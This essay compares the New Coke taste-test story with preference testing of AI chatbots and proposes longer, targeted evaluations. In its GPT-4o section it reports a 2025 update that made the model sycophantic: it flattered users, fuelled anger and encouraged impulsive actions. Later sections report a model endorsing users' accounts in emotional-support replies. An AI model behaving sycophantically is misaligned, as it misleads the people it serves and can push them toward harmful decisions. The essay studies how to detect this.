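In *Blink*, Malcolm Gladwell argues that sip tests misled Coca-Cola, because people may enjoy a sweeter drink for a mouthful and tire of it over a whole can. Mother Jones' *New Coke Didn’t Fail. It Was Murdered* replies that the company also surveyed people who had finished their cans, and they liked New Coke about as much as the sip testers had. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because people who dislike a drink are less likely to finish it.

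Coca-Cola's explanation is that the tests missed the bond people felt with the old drink. Telling tasters which formula was which didn't reveal that bond, as the new one's share rose to 61%. The Los Angeles Times' *Coke Fans in a Fizz Over New Formula* also reported that figure at the time. In the South, where much of the later anger arose, New Coke won by only 52% to 48% in blind tests but gained nine points when tasters knew the names. However, both drinks were Coca-Cola, and tasters could choose the new one without giving up the old one.

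The fact-checking site Snopes blames New Coke's failure on Coca-Cola not asking tasters how they would feel if the new drink replaced the old one, a question it avoided to keep the project secret. The company still had some warning, since about 12% of those who favoured Coke said they would be upset to lose it, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Mother Jones adds that executives expected a small, loud group of objectors but underestimated their influence on everyone else, which a two-cup taste test could not have measured.

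The best of these explanations seems to be that tasters weren't asked how much they would mind losing the old formula, because replacing a product can do more harm than good even when a majority prefers the new one. Suppose 55 of 100 drinkers mildly prefer the new formula, 33 mildly prefer the old one, and 12 strongly prefer the old one. If a mild preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 5, the change brings 55 units of benefit and 93 of loss. A developer who plans to withdraw an old model should therefore ask raters, after they choose, how much they would mind losing it.

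### Beyond the first sip

Food companies use home-use tests to find out how much people like a product in ordinary life. They give people full-sized portions in plain packaging, usually for several days, then ask for their ratings. When the test compares two products, half the people start with one and half with the other. Companies can also learn whether people finish the product, what they eat with it and whether they get bored of it. In a repeated-exposure test, researchers measure liking before and after many servings.

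Liking can fall within a single serving. *The relation between stimulated salivary flow and the temporal consumption experience* found that people's desire to drink more of a nutritional supplement fell significantly between the second and eighth sips. Pleasantness also fell, but narrowly missed significance. The experiment used only one drink, so it can't show whether a preference between two drinks would change.

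In *The Effect of Sugar-Free Versus Sugar-Sweetened Beverages on Satiety, Liking and Wanting*, children received either sugary or sugar-free drinks for 18 months without knowing which. Average liking on a five-point scale fell by 1.18 points in the sugar group and 1.04 in the sugar-free group. The sugary drinks were rated 0.4 points higher at the start and 0.2 points higher at the end, but chance could explain the narrowing. The first ratings were therefore a poor guide to how much the children would later like either drink, but a correct guide to which drink would have the higher average rating.

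Boredom isn't inevitable either. In *Effect of Replacing Sugar with Non-Caloric Sweeteners in Beverages*, liking tended to rise after repeated servings, although not significantly.

A preference reverses only if one product's appeal fades faster than the other's. If a new product starts 0.4 points ahead and its lead shrinks by 0.1 points a day, it will fall behind after four days. A former PepsiCo product developer told Gladwell that she had often seen home tests reverse the results of sip tests, but that is a recollection rather than data. Some chatbot features plausibly lose their appeal in this way. Praise or a joke may please a rater once but irritate a user who gets it fifty times a week.

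### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety tests, and experienced staff talked to the model. It then gave the new version to some users in a small A/B test and compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The automated results generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the positive signals from users.

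The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. One change rewarded the kind of response that users marked with a thumbs-up, and others involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

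Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward favours an honest response over a flattering one by 0.30, and that each of three changes favours the flattering response by 0.12. The honest response still scores higher with one or two of the changes, but all three together add 0.36 to the flattering response, which is enough to put it ahead. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem, because no single change outweighs the main reward.

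OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, but that wasn't enough here, because its A/B test measured what users liked, and they liked the update.

### What a better preference test could have caught

Reporting results separately for each kind of prompt might have helped. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) raises the possibility that the update was a better assistant for most tasks but failed at personal reflection and debate. An overall win rate can hide such a failure. If a new model wins 54% of preferences on 98% of prompts and loses every time on the other 2%, it still wins 52.9% overall.

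The developer could also have responses judged by someone other than the person who wrote the prompt. Lambert quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person does both. Someone reading another person's angry message has less reason to enjoy a reply that takes the writer's side. Asking judges a directed question, such as "which response is more willing to disagree when it should?", would help too. Surge AI's evaluators marked some GPT-4o conversations as sycophantic, so ordinary people can sometimes recognise it.

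No preference test could have detected the harm if users and outside raters both liked the bad advice. A larger sample would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Some consequences also come after the person has voted, such as when someone quits a job in anger because a chatbot approved of the plan.

Lambert argues that researchers instinctively trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. That instinct is sometimes right, because experienced testers will probably find something odd about almost any changed model. When they do, the release should wait until someone has turned their unease into a question that others can test. OpenAI went further and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

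### Emotional support that looks equally helpful

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, looked directly at what preference ratings can miss. They took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 Luna answer each one three times. The model had no special instruction the first time, an instruction to answer as a close friend the second, and an instruction to answer as a licensed therapist the third. Two other AI models then scored nine behaviours, which fell into three groups:

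- soothing, such as calming someone or recognising their feelings
- reframing, such as offering another explanation of what happened
- endorsing, such as agreeing that a friend was to blame or stating the friend's motives as fact.

The table shows how far each instruction moved the scores from the default, in standard deviations, and how helpful lay raters found the responses.

| | Default | Friend | Therapist |
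|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0 | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | 0 | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | 0 | +0.21 | −0.10 |
| Helpfulness, from 0 to 4 | 2.73 | 2.87 | 2.78 |

Ninety-four American adults rated helpfulness, each reading one post and its three responses in random order. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat ratings less than half a point apart as equivalent. The friend led the therapist by about 0.10 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27, so the two counted as equally helpful even though the friend endorsed people's accounts more and questioned them less.

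The same raters also looked for each behaviour. Two clinically trained annotators had agreed on 30 instances of endorsement in a subset of the responses, and a majority of the lay raters spotted 18 of them (60%). Chi and colleagues describe this as a blind spot for endorsement, but the lay raters also spotted only 67% of the reframing, and with 30 instances of endorsement, chance could explain the difference between the two rates. Endorsement seems hard for anyone to judge, since the two annotators' agreement with each other on it was only 0.40. The lay raters' average agreed with the annotators' average about as well, at 0.41, although averages agree more easily than individuals do.

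The results show that similar ratings are no evidence of similar behaviour. If two versions of a model split preferences evenly, one could still be much more willing to confirm a user's worst suspicion. The study doesn't show that people prefer harmful support, because the lay raters scored responses instead of choosing between them, they weren't the people in distress, and nobody measured what happened to anyone afterwards. Endorsement can also be right, since some of the people who posted may have been treated badly.

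### Newer models that lost to an older one

Users can also reject a model that is stronger on technical tests. Bhatia reports that in July 2026, all three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family lost to the older GPT-5.2 Chat on HUMAINE, Prolific's blind comparison of models by ordinary users. GPT-5.2 Chat ranked 11th of 54.

| Model | Intended use | Win rate against GPT-5.2 Chat | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
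| Terra | Everyday business tasks | 43% | 27 |
| Luna | Speed and low cost | 36% | 36 |
| Sol | Hard reasoning and long tasks | 33% | 38 |

These win rates are estimates from Prolific's ranking formula, which also uses matches against other models. Bhatia says the family launched with strong benchmark results in coding and security, but gives no figures.

The raters may have rarely needed those skills. Prolific classified 116,000 HUMAINE conversations in June 2026, and fewer than 3% were requests for technical help. Suppose Sol beat GPT-5.2 Chat on 95% of technical prompts and 31% of the rest. Its overall win rate would be 33% if 3% of prompts were technical, but 82% for a company where 80% were.

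Bhatia favors conversational tuning as the explanation. OpenAI tuned GPT-5.2 Chat for conversation, while its models built mainly for reasoning have all ranked in HUMAINE's bottom third. If Bhatia is right, the comparison is a poor test of a training gain because the two models were built for different purposes.

Raters may also have been judging manner, since they complained that the new models were brief and lacked warmth. But brevity can be a real fault if someone planning a trip needs the missing details. These users also preferred Terra to Sol for more than its tone. In 199 conversations comparing the two directly, Terra won 74% of the verdicts on task performance and 61% of those on communication style, excluding ties.

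An automated analysis found the three models the least flattering of the 54. All three rarely flattered and lost to GPT-5.2 Chat, so comparing them with each other can't show whether more flattery would have helped them with raters. The evidence therefore doesn't support Bhatia's conclusion that flattering less did not hurt them. A better experiment would have one model answer the same prompts with and without compliments.

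A company choosing a chatbot for the general public should take these results seriously, but they are almost no help in choosing a coding agent.

### Four ways to get closer to real use

Developers can adapt the home-use test, in which each person uses one unnamed model for a week and the other for the next, with half the people starting on each. At the end they say which they would keep and how much they would mind losing the other. Because each person gives only one preference, detecting a 3-point margin with 90% power requires 2,920 people who have a preference. The models will also be harder to disguise, since a week is long enough to learn how a model tends to respond.

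Delayed judgments need fewer people if the developer asks the same ones twice. Suppose 400 people state a preference straight away and 212 of them, or 53%, choose the new model. A week later, 40 of those 212 have switched to the old model and 16 others have switched to the new one. The new model's share is now 188 of 400, or 47%. Only the people who switched provide evidence of a change, and the test statistic is

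(40 − 16) / √(40 + 16) ≈ 3.2,

well above the 1.96 needed. With two separate groups of 400, the same change from 53% to 47% would give a statistic of only 1.7.

Delaying the judgment is useful only if people learn more about the responses in the meantime. Someone who reads two recipes and cooks one of them learns nothing more about the other. For advice that people act on, it is better to give each person a response from one randomly chosen model and compare outcomes between the groups.

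A quicker test is to have a specialist check the facts before raters choose. The developer gives half of the raters the two responses alone and the other half the same responses with the specialist's list of errors. Assigning raters at random ensures that the lists are the only systematic difference between the groups. The specialist shouldn't know which model wrote which response, and should check both equally thoroughly. If raters choose the new model 53% of the time without the lists and 45% with them, those without the lists were missing errors they cared about.

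Known harms need a separate test that a model must pass, however large its lead in the preference test. To test for sycophancy, a developer could describe the same quarrel from each person's side and count how often the model tells both that they are right. If a model shows no failures in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar conversations. Chi and colleagues recommend combining users' ratings with expert checks of specific behaviours, and using AI judges to monitor those behaviours at scale. These checks don't cover harms nobody has thought of, which is a good reason to release a model to a small group first and let testers explore it freely.

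### When a short test is enough

Short tests are still worth running because they take much less time. If a rater judges 20 pairs in half an hour, the 3,650 judgments needed to detect a 3-point margin (allowing for 20% ties) take about 91 hours of reading. The two-week version needs thousands of people for two weeks each, and some will drop out.

The evidence against short tests is also weaker than the New Coke story suggests. The children's favourite kind of drink didn't change in 18 months. *Characterizing Individual Differences in Sweet Taste Hedonics* (Cheung, Kramer and colleagues, 2022) measured how much sugar 21 adults liked, in a laboratory and at home, and found that repeated tests were similarly consistent in both places. The study was small and doesn't show that a quick taste predicts months of use, but it gives no reason to distrust a result just because it came from a laboratory.

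Many changes to a model have effects that a reader can judge in one sitting. If training was meant to make explanations clearer or stop the model from ignoring half of a question, a blind comparison of single responses is a sensible test. A longer test is worth running when the change affects how the model treats people over time, for instance through its memory, its personality or a reward based on users' approval. The developer should decide whether to run the longer test before seeing the short test's result. Otherwise only models that win the short test will get a longer one, which excludes any losing model that people would have come to prefer after a week.
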